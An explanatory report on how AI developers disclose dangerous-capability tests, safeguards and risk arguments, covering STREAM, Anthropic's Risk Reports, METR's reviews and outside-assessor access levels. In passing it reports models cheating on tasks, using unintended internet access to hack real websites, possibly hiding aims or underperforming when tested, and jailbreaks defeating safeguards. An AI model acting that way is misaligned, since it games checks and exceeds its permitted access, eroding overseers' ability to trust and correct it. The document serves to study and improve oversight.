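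Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other studies and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. One comparison favors Gemini, because it took an easier version of the virology test than the experts did. Still, readers could not have learned from Google's chart alone that the model was near expert level.

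No report met the remaining seven criteria. None gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation or a clear statement of which results would have changed its conclusion. The missing sample question matters most for private tests. Anthropic described one such test as 33 questions on biological weapons and the steps in making them, but readers can't tell from this whether the model had to recall facts or plan something difficult.

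As of early November 2026, nobody appears to have published a similar scoring of 2026 reports or a second version of STREAM. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and some later reporting supports this. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that OpenAI switched off its biological content filters for the tests, so readers know that the high scores describe the model without that protection.

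### Demands that go beyond STREAM

STREAM covers only a small part of what a developer might test. It doesn't cover cyberattacks or models that act on their own. It offers only preliminary advice for studies that compare people with and without a model, such as explaining how the researchers chose the task.

A comparison by the Future of Life Institute is broader but less detailed. It records what eight developers disclosed about four kinds of risk for models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

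| Risk | Describes its tests | Mentions testing, with few or no details | Discloses nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI | Meta | DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba |
| Cyberattacks | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI | Meta | DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba |
| Automated AI research | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | None | Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba |
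| Deception and misaligned aims | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI | None | Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba |

The Institute also looks for things that STREAM doesn't require, such as where a model falls in the company's own safety framework. Google, for example, disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. The Institute also counts information published outside the model report, such as a separate technical paper on Gemini's capacity for deception, while a STREAM scorer would ignore it.

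The two assessments require very different levels of detail. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an earlier edition of the comparison, rated Anthropic's biological reporting for Claude Opus 4 as highly detailed, with more than ten evaluations. Under STREAM, no benchmark in the same report met half of the applicable criteria. Both judgements are reasonable, because Anthropic disclosed much more than most of its competitors but not enough for an outsider to check the results.

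The two comparisons also disagree about whether Google provided human baselines for its biological tests. The Institute lists them among the details provided, but Reed and colleagues found none. The two groups may have read different versions of the document or counted different things as a baseline. Reed and colleagues' judgements are easier to check because they published a reason for each one.

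The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives more recent grades, based on evidence up to 3 June 2026. For information sharing, it gave Anthropic a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each a B−, and six other developers between D+ and D−. These grades cover ten indicators of general openness, so they can't show whether reports on biological tests have improved.

METR asks for even broader disclosure. In June 2025, it published *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, which it describes as a set of areas for transparency and specific technical questions that a developer could answer. METR starts from the risks of frontier AI as a whole, whereas a STREAM scorer starts from the tests that a developer chose to report. A company could fully satisfy STREAM without publishing anything about dangers outside chemistry and biology.

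Other bodies are working on related standards. IAPS's guide to reporting on internal use is meant to satisfy three regulatory frameworks at once. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, reported in February that its AI centre had opened draft best practices for automated benchmark evaluations to public comment. Neither extends STREAM to a new domain.

### Reasons to withhold information

As with threat models, the most serious objection to disclosure is that it may help attackers. They may learn which ideas are worth pursuing even from a general report. But most of what STREAM requires, such as the number of questions, the margin of error and the graders' qualifications, would be useless to them. A sample question is more sensitive, but a developer can black out details such as the name of a pathogen, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study. Publishing one question instead of the whole test also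 makes it much less likely that future models will train on the answers.

Elicitation methods are harder to disclose because the prompts and tools that got a model to show a dangerous ability could help someone else do the same. They may also be valuable to competitors. Reed and colleagues suspect that developers leave them out for one or both reasons. They suggest that developers publish as much as possible and give the rest to an independent party, which can then confirm publicly that the work followed good practice.

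An industry proposal, Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), similarly sorts the findings of biological evaluations into those to make public, those to share only with trusted experts, and those the developer keeps private. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 had already promised public transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) records that they also promised to share further details with trusted parties such as their home governments.

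Tiered disclosure is a good answer to both worries, as long as the developer can't move an embarrassing result into a private tier by calling it dangerous. The Seoul wording doesn't prevent this, because it allows secrecy when the commercial cost is "disproportionate to the societal benefit" and leaves that judgement to the company. STREAM is stricter because it gives a developer credit for withheld information only if an outsider has seen it.

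The outside assessor also has to be free to speak. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR acknowledged that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment, and that it had tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions but wants clearer standards for what the assessor and the public should see. A reader commenting on the report pointed out that companies could leave the process at any time without announcing it. If one did, the public might not know that anything was missing.

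Disclosure might also discourage developers from looking for risks. A company that publishes a worrying result may face bad press, lawsuits or new regulation, which it could avoid by never running the test. STREAM does little about this because its scorers grade each reported benchmark separately. A company that describes one easy test well could outscore a company that ran ten difficult tests and described them briefly. The Future of Life Institute's comparison works better here because its table shows a gap when a company doesn't test for a risk. Readers should use the two together, checking first which risks a developer tested for and then whether it reported each test well enough to be believed.

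### When a complete report describes a poor test

STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting, so a developer can earn full marks for a badly designed test if the report gives readers enough information to see the test's flaws. Scoring the reporting separately from the test is sensible, but it can mislead people who read only the score. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a newer system that measures how completely developers document their evaluations, warns that companies may present a high completeness score as proof of a rigorous test.

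Readers also can't check some claims from the report alone. Heron 3's developer can truthfully say that it tried six prompts, but readers can't know whether a seventh would have raised the score by 20 points. Nor can they tell whether the developer omitted a test it ran because it disliked the result.

Registering the tests in advance would make such omissions harder. If a company tells an outside institute which tests it will run and which scores would worry it, the institute can notice if the company drops a test or changes a threshold. Reed and colleagues want developers to publish at least an indicative set of worrying results, which developers could later revise if they explain why. STREAM doesn't require registration. A developer can get full credit by stating whether it registered its interpretation in advance, even if it did not.

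## From capability to remaining risk

A model that can help someone make a weapon does harm only if someone tries to make the weapon, gets the model's help despite the safeguards, and succeeds because of that help. Capability tests give evidence mainly about how much the model can help. To judge residual risk, an assessor also has to estimate how many people might try, how likely each is to try, how well the safeguards work, and how much damage a successful attempt would do.

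### Multiplying out the risk

The simplest way to combine these estimates, leaving safeguards aside for now, is to multiply them:

added harm per year = actors × yearly chance of an attempt × change in success rate × harm per success

The change in success rate is the rate with the model minus the rate without it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people or groups might attempt a biological attack and each has a 0.1% chance of trying in a given year, which makes one attempt a year on average. If 2% of attempts succeed without the model and each success kills 10,000 people, the expected toll without the model is 200 deaths a year.

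To estimate the model's effect, an assessor might use the success ratio of 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) from the 2025 laboratory trial with novices.

| Success ratio | Success rate with the model | Change in success rate | Added successes per year | Added deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 1.48% | −0.52 points | −0.0052 | −52 |
| 1.4 | 2.8% | +0.8 points | 0.008 | 80 |
| 2.62 | 5.24% | +3.24 points | 0.0324 | 324 |

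The middle row amounts to one extra successful attack every 125 years, and the bottom row to one every 31 years. In the top row the model saves lives, which could happen if its bad advice wasted attackers' time. A developer that published only the middle figure would hide that the same trial is compatible with four times as much added harm.

The other inputs are even less certain. If there are 10,000 potential attackers instead of 1,000, every figure in the last two columns is ten times larger, and testing the model can't establish which number is right. Two assessors could therefore accept the same test results and still disagree a hundredfold about the risk, because one estimates 100 potential attackers and the other 10,000. They can't settle that disagreement with the formula, but they can use it to identify which input they disagree about.

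It also assumes that the model doesn't change how many people attempt an attack. If twice as many people tried because a model made an attack look feasible, the expected toll would rise by 200 deaths a year, even with the success rate still at 2%. That increase is larger than the one in the middle row of the table, and a trial that recruits its participants can't detect it.

Anthropic faced these problems when it assessed its own models in its February 2026 *Risk Report*. The report cites a GovAI paper on converting capability evaluations into risk assessments and concludes, with a great deal of uncertainty, that AI could materially increase the likelihood of a chemical or biological attack. Anthropic says it is hard to tell from high test scores how much a model would really help an attacker, because it doesn't know how skilled the attackers would be, experts disagree about the importance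 of tacit knowledge, and it has to test harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

### Why a ratio for one task doesn't apply to a whole attack

The table also applies the ratio of 1.4 to the 2%, which the trial doesn't justify. The ratio describes a typical single task in a working laboratory, while the 2% describes a whole attack, which includes work the participants never had to do.

A model's effect on single tasks does not determine its effect on a whole attack. Suppose an attack has five steps and the model multiplies the chance of success on each by 1.4. If the steps are independent, the success rate for the whole attack rises by a factor of 1.4⁵, or about 5.4, which would take it from 2% to almost 11%. But if nearly all attackers fail at one step and the model doesn't help with it, the success rate for the whole attack barely changes.

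A ratio of test scores is an even weaker guide to a ratio of success rates. Anthropic ran a trial in which people had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans. People with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average and the control group 25%, a ratio of 2.53. But every participant made critical mistakes. A plan with a fatal error fails whether it scores 63% or 25%, so 2.53 is not a valid multiplier for a real success rate.

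### What developers should show about safeguards

Safeguards add another factor to the formula, the share of attackers who still get the model's help. If safeguards stop 90% of attackers, the 80 added deaths in the middle row fall to 8. The 90% estimate therefore matters as much as any capability test result, and developers need comparable evidence for it.

The Frontier Model Forum's report on safeguards, which it calls mitigations, sorts them into five types and describes their limits fairly frankly.

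| Type of safeguard | Example | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting what the model knows | Removing dangerous material from the training data | The model may work out the missing knowledge from related material, and useful science disappears too |
| Shaping behaviour | Training the model to refuse | Further training can quickly undo it, and jailbreaks can bypass it |
| Detecting and intervening | Classifiers, which are programs that flag or block harmful text | Strict settings also block legitimate requests |
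| Controlling access | Identity checks, staged release, isolated environments | Checks cost users privacy and convenience |
| Supporting outside defences | Helping others to screen orders for synthetic DNA | Other organisations have to act on the help |

Because each type of safeguard has weaknesses, developers usually combine several. The Forum wants developers to test safeguards both individually, to find which one is failing, and together, to find whether they share a weakness. Suppose two safeguards each stop 90% of attackers. If their failures are unrelated, 1% of attackers get past both. If the same jailbreak defeats both, 10% do, the same as with one safeguard.

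A catch rate is also incomplete without the false-alarm rate. Suppose 10 in every 10 million conversations are dangerous, and a classifier catches nine of them but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will flag about 10,000 harmless conversations along with the nine dangerous ones. A developer under commercial pressure may make such a classifier less sensitive, so readers need to know whether the published catch rate was measured at the setting customers use.

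Testers who attack safeguards should have at least the access and resources that real attackers would have. According to the Forum, many developers give them more, to err on the side of caution. Developers use internal teams, specialist firms, academics and public bounty programmes. Internal teams know the system best but may share their employer's blind spots. Attackers develop new methods, so testing has to continue after release, and a figure like 90% describes a safeguard only at the time of the test.

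Some developers and outside researchers have begun to combine this evidence in models of residual risk. They estimate how much effort it takes to get around the safeguards, ask experts how many attackers would make that effort, and vary each assumption to see which affects the result most. The Forum describes this work as exploratory, but it is the only part of the Forum's advice that would produce the number required for the formula.

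### Results before and after safeguards

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at the research non-profit FAR.AI recommend that developers publish two sets of results, one for a version of the model that refuses nothing and one for the version with its safeguards. They explain what readers could conclude from each combination of results.

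| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability | Refuses dangerous requests | Release is probably safe, even with open weights |
| No dangerous ability | Often complies | Release may be safe, but more capable models will need better safeguards |
| Dangerous ability | Refuses dangerous requests | The developer may offer the model as a restricted service but should keep the weights private and secure |
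| Dangerous ability | Often complies | The developer needs stronger safeguards before any release |

The second and third rows best show why developers should publish results both with and without safeguards. A reader who saw only the results with safeguards would prefer the model in the third row, because it refuses. But that model becomes dangerous if someone steals the weights or finds a good jailbreak, while the model in the second row does not.

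Neither result is as definite as the table suggests. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that testers may not draw out a model's full ability, and that tests of safeguards give only a lower bound on the harm an attacker could do, since someone may later invent a better jailbreak. Developers also often can't say whether a model has a dangerous ability. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 its stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule the ability out, even though the model's result in the planning trial, 2.53, was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8.

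When Bowen and colleagues reviewed company practice in early 2025, they found detailed results both with and without safeguards in OpenAI's report on its o1 model. Anthropic had published only results without safeguards, and Google, for Gemini 1.5, only results with them. DeepSeek and Alibaba had given no details of either. Results labelled "without safeguards" could also mislead, because some versions that Meta described as having no guardrails still refused requests. A developer should therefore also publish the refusal rate of its unrestricted version.

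### Writing the argument down

Test results and safeguard results support a conclusion only when someone explains how they fit together. Engineers in other dangerous industries do this in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed safety cases for AI developers, who should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

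A safety case starts from a main claim, such as "releasing this model through our website adds very little risk of a biological attack". The developer divides it into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, and lists the assumptions that connect the evidence to the claim. The case also states the context it applies to, because a case for a closed model no longer holds once the weights are public. The main advantage over an ordinary report is that a critic can identify a failed claim and see what else depends on it. The main danger is that a developer starts from the conclusion it wants and looks for evidence to support it.

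In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases before frontier training runs continue, not only before release. Making the case at this stage could prevent the most harm, since a model can be dangerous inside the company before it is released. These safety cases would also be harder to write because a model in training is still changing. The developer would have to rely more on forecasts and on the strength of its containment than on tests of a finished model.

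Anthropic's Risk Reports are among the fullest published arguments of this kind, although Anthropic doesn't present them as formal safety cases. Each report covers all the company's models, including those it uses only internally, along with its safeguards and security, whereas a system card describes one model. The reports grew out of Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), which covered only sabotage. Anthropic planned to publish a new Risk Report every three to six months.

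For each danger, Anthropic estimates both the marginal risk and the absolute risk, meaning the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. Giving both is a good way to address risk creep, because if a competitor already offers attackers the same help, Anthropic's marginal risk is close to zero but the absolute risk is unchanged.

The February ratings covered four dangers.

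| Danger | What Anthropic fears | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | A model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Models speed up research so much that they upset the balance of power or escape control | Very low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Individuals or small groups get help with an existing weapon | Very low but not negligible |
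| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Better-resourced groups create something worse than past catastrophes | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Because these ratings are words, readers can't compare them with a figure like one attack in 125 years. Two readers could both agree that a risk is "very low" but have in mind probabilities that differ by a factor of 100.

### The argument about known biological weapons

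Anthropic's argument about known weapons shows how a developer can find a worrying capability and still rate the remaining risk as low. The argument depends on four main claims, each with an assumption that could fail.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The weaker models would help attackers little | A ratio of 1.70 in the planning trial, and lower scores in biology | Tests of planning and knowledge predict real help |
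| Attackers can't get sustained help from the stronger models | Anthropic knew of no public jailbreak that worked across the whole subject since May 2025 | Attackers need help for weeks or months |
| Customers with unfiltered access won't misuse it | Anthropic vets them by hand and watches for stolen credentials | Vetting keeps working as more customers get access |
| Attackers can't steal the weights | Stricter security for the stronger models | The thief isn't a state or a sophisticated insider |

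For the strongest models, the assessment of remaining risk depends almost entirely on the safeguards. Anthropic didn't repeat the planning trial with Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, and reused the result from Opus 4. It reserves such trials for weaker models that might not need the strict safeguards. This saves money, since another high score wouldn't change which safeguards the model gets, but it also means nobody measures how much harm would follow if the safeguards failed.

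The evidence for the second claim is better than most. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new jailbreak that works across the subject, and an average of more than 100 people a month have tried to find one. They and other testers found some. Anthropic says that most of these jailbreaks seemed to make the model's answers worse, but that fixing the jailbreaks took longer than the company had hoped.

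This claim assumes that attackers need advice throughout a project lasting months, and that assumption matters more than the number of jailbreaks. Anthropic had earlier predicted that an effective public jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Help on one day in ten is worth little to an attacker who needs regular advice, but an attacker who can get a usable plan from a single session can wait for a jailbreak. If each day independently has a one-in-ten chance of offering one, the attacker has a 96% chance of getting a usable day within a month. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't be confident in this assumption and would trust its safeguards less if short conversations turned out to be enough.

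Anthropic also exempted some users from the filters. One life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, a few hundred other users had them, and Anthropic was willing to exempt any number of suitably authorised American government users. There are good reasons for each of these, because legitimate biologists need answers that the filters block. But a catch rate measured on the public product doesn't apply to exempt users, and the argument for exempting them depends on vetting.

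### What the August report changed

The next Risk Report, published on 14 August and covering events up to 15 July, disclosed a serious gap in the safeguards. As The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with the blocking classifiers, until April 2026.

The gap therefore existed when Anthropic published its February argument, which said the company periodically checked whether its safeguards covered the different places where it offered its models. Contractors are presumably fewer and easier to trace than the public, so the added harm may have been slight. But testing how well a classifier works won't reveal that it isn't running, so a developer also has to show where its safeguards are switched on. That is probably easier to audit than most of the argument.

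Anthropic also raised its risk estimate for misalignment in high-stakes settings, the successor to the sabotage category, from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) describes a similar increase for known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". It also describes the rating for automated research as staying at "low", but with less conviction. Anthropic's formal rating in February was "very low", but it had used both terms in the section on automated research, which shows how little readers can learn about small changes from a verbal scale.

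The argument about misalignment became much more formal. According to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic divides the risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that appears across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each, it multiplies the probability of the misalignment, the expected harm if it occurs, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The formula for attackers uses the same kind of multiplication, and in both formulas nobody can measure the hardest inputs. thezvi accepts the equations as true by definition but doubts that anyone can supply the values.

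Anthropic also argues that it has covered enough of the ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. It lists eight, including tampering with safety research and influencing government decisions. thezvi objects that ruling out eight scenarios gives little evidence about a ninth, especially when the developer designed its defences with those eight in mind. Anthropic's belief that it would notice serious misbehaviour is also open to doubt. thezvi points to an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found this only when events at OpenAI prompted a retrospective review.

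Anthropic seems to have taken some of this uncertainty into account. Its claims together implied a very low risk, but it rated the risk "low" because it was less sure of them. That is a reasonable way to handle doubt about an argument's structure, though readers can't tell from the label how much Anthropic adjusted for the uncertainty.

The list of dangers omits cyberattacks, so they receive no risk rating, even though they are the biggest cause of change in the document, according to rud.is.

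### METR's review of the sabotage argument

METR has checked two of Anthropic's arguments from early 2026 in detail, with access to unpublished material. In its reviews, METR judges separately whether Anthropic gave enough information, whether Anthropic's reasoning supports its claims, and whether METR agrees with those claims. The last two judgments can differ because a badly supported claim can still be true.

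The first argument concerned sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but it was less satisfied with the four general claims behind that rating.

| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4.6 | Reasoning | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| Its training was unlikely to give it dangerous, consistent aims of its own | Sufficient | Agrees |
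| Tests and monitoring found no evidence of such aims | Sufficient | Agrees |
| It is very unlikely to be able to hide such aims from those tests | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| Its limited abilities, together with monitoring, make ambitious harm very difficult | Significant issues | Agrees |

The third claim supports the second. Finding no evidence of dangerous aims is reassuring only if the model couldn't have hidden them, and METR wasn't convinced of that. Anthropic had relied heavily on artificial scenarios without examining in depth how often the model recognised them as tests or what it did differently when it did. METR also knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. While measuring time horizons, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it hadn't checked the two models in the same way. This suggested that worse behaviour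 could also have escaped notice, though none of what METR found amounted to a dangerous plan.

METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mostly on a small staff survey and made few predictions that a test could prove wrong. METR recommended harder capability tests and automatic monitoring of nearly all of Anthropic's internal coding sessions with Claude, up from about 10%.

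These problems affected three of the eight scenarios, where METR only "mostly" agreed that the risk was small. It fully agreed about the other five. METR (2026) had reached the same overall verdict on an earlier draft, and Anthropic's revisions between February and March removed two significant and six minor issues. The review was still useful because it improved the argument before the public saw the final version.

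METR was more confident partly because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An outsider judging the risk after release can legitimately use that evidence, but a developer can't have it when deciding whether to release a model. It is also weaker evidence about sabotage than about most dangers, because successful sabotage might go unnoticed for a long time.

### METR's review of the argument about automated research

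METR was much more critical of the February section on automated research and development. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe was very low because Opus 4.6 was far from being able to automate Anthropic's research. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the rating but finds that Anthropic's evidence doesn't adequately support it.

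Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy. Opus 4.6 almost completely solved most of the tasks in one research set. On another set, a score below 0.6 would have led Anthropic to rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher, but the model scored 0.613. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey in which it asked 16 members of its technical staff whether better tools and scaffolding could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

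The lowest answer available was "unlikely", meaning a probability below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. Even if all 16 people had chosen it and been right, the risk could have been anywhere below 50%, a range far too wide to support "very low". METR suggests adding an option for probabilities below 1% or letting people give any percentage.

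Five of the 16 initially chose an answer above the lowest. Three thought such a replacement was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It didn't question the others in the same way. METR has no particular reason to think that Anthropic pressed anyone, but following up only on the alarming answers can only make the result less alarming. The survey's title and wording also suggested that its purpose was to rule the capability out.

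METR doubts that staff can judge such questions reliably, because developers in its randomised trials misjudged how AI affected their work. A larger survey would reduce chance variation but would not correct a mistake that most of the staff share.

METR has two further objections to Anthropic's reasoning, which would remain even if the survey were perfect. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for every other field because it assumed models would automate AI research first. METR thinks this assumption is probably right but wants an argument for it. METR also points out that AI could greatly speed up research without automating all of it. If models did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, progress might still become dangerously fast. Anthropic's survey makes this harder to dismiss, because the median respondent estimated that Opus 4.6 had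 raised their productivity by 100%. Such estimates may be far too high, but Anthropic can't easily ignore them while relying on the same staff's judgement about replacement.

METR accepted the rating because of evidence from outside the report. METR's own evaluations suggested that the model couldn't automate research, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that it had automated research in any dangerous field. The lack of reports is more persuasive here than it was for sabotage, since many people would try to automate research and would probably announce it if they succeeded. METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the original report.

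METR wrote two versions of this review. The original assessed Anthropic's report as it stood on 27 April, and the updated one assumed changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. The main difference concerns one of the five people whom Anthropic contacted again, who never directly answered the question but was counted among those who said the model didn't meet the threshold. METR called this a significant problem with the information in the original review. It dropped the problem from the updated review, along with one minor issue, because it expected Anthropic to correct the count. All the significant objections to the reasoning remain, so the correction made the report more accurate but didn't strengthen its argument. METR recommends that readers use the original.

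The miscount also shows how much even a well-informed reviewer depends on the developer. METR, too, had written in its March review of the sabotage argument that all five people changed their answers, and it learned otherwise only through later correspondence with Anthropic. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of both reviews. METR wants to replace that veto with a right to remove only sensitive details.

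The review ran from 6 March to 27 April, and models changed in the meantime. METR's agreement covers Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, and explicitly excludes the newer Claude Mythos Preview. By August, according to thezvi, Anthropic was assessing an unreleased model that it intended to use only internally and that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request outside reviews of Risk Reports since the company changed its policy in April (Anthropic, 2026). It didn't request one for the August report.

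## Checks by outside assessors

METR found the gaps in Anthropic's arguments because Anthropic showed it unpublished material. Some new laws require audits, but otherwise outsiders usually need a developer's permission to look inside its assessment, and the developer has a large say in the terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply.

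### Three jobs for an outsider

An outside assessor can repeat or extend a developer's tests, review the reasoning from the results to a decision, or design its own assessment. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes all three from the industry's perspective.

Repeating a test shows whether the result depended on incidental details of how the developer ran it. Assessors seldom rerun everything, and concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. According to the Forum, they often find small but important problems, such as a bug, a biased scoring rule, or a score that changes when someone rewords the question. To repeat a test, they need almost the same version of the model and a complete record of the original prompts and scoring rules, which the Forum says is often difficult to arrange.

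Repeating a test exactly also repeats any flaw in its design. If a hacking exercise mostly measures skill at puzzles, a second team will get the same misleading score. Some assessors therefore examine the design instead, ideally before the developer has finished it. Others extend the developer's work, such as a biosecurity specialist who writes new tests for a company that lacks the expertise. This can greatly improve the developer's assessment, but the specialist is then contributing to it more than checking it.

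An assessor who reviews the argument looks for errors in its reasoning. The Forum's examples include treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, citing only favourable results, and assuming that attackers won't try simple tricks. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are mostly of this kind. The main weakness of such reviews is that documents describe how a system should work, which may differ from how it does work. A reviewer who read only Anthropic's description of its biological filters could have approved the argument without learning that the filters were off for contractors.

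In an independent assessment, the outside assessor chooses the method and often the question. METR has its own tasks for measuring autonomy, and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. If outsiders reach the developer's conclusion using a different method, the two are less likely to have made the same mistake. The Forum warns that outsiders' methods vary in quality, and that few people are both skilled at elicitation and deeply knowledgeable about a field like biology.

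The Forum wants outside assessments only "where appropriate", and it leaves that judgement to developers. It suggests that confirming the developer's work may be enough for a model far from any threshold, while a model close to one might also need independent tests. This saves the time of experts, who are scarce. But the developer's tests, which the outsider is supposed to check, determine how far from a threshold the model appears to be. The Forum also allows a developer's own staff to carry out open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the original team. These staff may know the system better than any outsider, but a reader who distrusts the company has little reason to trust them more than their colleagues.

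Developers often divide testing among many outsiders. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists at least nine testers for one developer, including two government institutes. SecureBio tested biological risks, Apollo Research looked for covert behaviour, and the security firm Pattern Labs simulated attacks on networks. Evaluators could publish their work independently, but only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted it. A long list like this shows that several outsiders tested parts of the model, but not that anyone outside the company checked its overall judgement of the risk.

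### Three levels of access

"External testing" can mean a few days with a public product or a month with a model's internals. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels so that developers and assessors can say how much access they mean. The levels cover access to the model, information about it, and time for testing.

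Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | What the assessor can do | What the developer discloses | What the assessor may still get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the answers and written reasoning, with filters on or off, including from a low-refusal version and snapshots saved during training | The model's standing instructions and tools, sensitive topics in its training data, brief statements about internal tests, and how well its safeguards perform | Conclude that the model lacks an ability that better elicitation would reveal, or accept internal results without being able to check them |
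| AL2 | Retrain the model on the assessor's own data, change how it selects words, and see the probability of each word and the filters' responses | How the developer ran its tests, and the model's settings in use | Miss a behaviour that appears only under a rare trigger, or a sign of underperformance visible only in the model's internal activity |
| AL3 | Inspect and alter the model's internal activity, and examine the filters directly | The contents of the training data, full test reports and transcripts, and the thresholds at which filters act | Misread the internal activity, or assume that a well-tested model is also well supervised inside the company |

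At AL1, an assessor has to infer everything from samples of the model's answers. If a model picks the dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question 2% of the time, an assessor who asks the question 50 times has a 36% chance of never seeing that answer. An assessor with access to the model's probabilities can read the 2% directly. Access to probabilities is less of an advantage on long tasks, where success depends on many decisions in a row. Retraining the model helps there, because it can bring out abilities that prompting does not reveal.

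Limited access can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. An assessor who knows little about the training data can't rule out that a high score comes from memorised answers, and one who is short of time can't rerun a suspicious result.

Brief statements about internal tests give an assessor very little to check. When METR evaluated GPT-5, OpenAI attested that its own results did not contradict METR's findings. This attestation was better than none, because OpenAI would be embarrassed if it were found to be false, but METR could not use it to find a mistake in OpenAI's tests.

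The proposal is less clear about time. Charnock and colleagues describe AL2 as allowing a longer evaluation than AL1, but their tables give both levels the same minimum of 20 business days. AL3 requires more than 20. In practice, assessors have often had less time than any of the three levels requires. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, assessors usually can't design new tests, build suitable scaffolds or repeat runs that failed.

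Developers' main objection to deeper access is security. An assessor who sees word probabilities may be able to work out part of a model's architecture, and one who sees its internals may be able to reconstruct some of its weights. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers or having assessors work on site, and they consider AL2 clearly feasible. The case for AL3 is more tentative because most of the evidence for its methods comes from open-weight models, and as of January 2026 no outside assessor appeared to have tried them on a closed one.

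Assessors need different kinds of access for different tasks. An assessor who reviews an argument needs the full reports and transcripts of AL3 but may need little access to the model. An assessor who repeats a test needs the original prompts and scoring rules, which the brief statements of AL1 don't include. An assessor who suspects deliberate underperformance needs deep access to the model. Developers can mix the levels, but one kind of access can't fully replace another. For example, even complete knowledge of the training data may not reveal a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

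OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) observes that earlier evaluations often treated models like chatbots. To evaluate an agent, assessors also need its tools and scaffold.

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1 in 2025 as a standard for the minimum operating conditions of independent evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, it calls for enough technical access to assess the characteristic being tested. Where relevant, evaluators should also get the model's standing instructions, information about its training, the developer's internal results and a list of known weaknesses. If users can retrain the model, evaluators should be able to as well. This is a sensible minimum, because otherwise a customer could discover abilities that the official assessor had no means of finding. But how much access is enough depends on the test, and AEF-1 doesn't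 settle this. The three levels describe the options more precisely, but don't establish when a developer must offer each one.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

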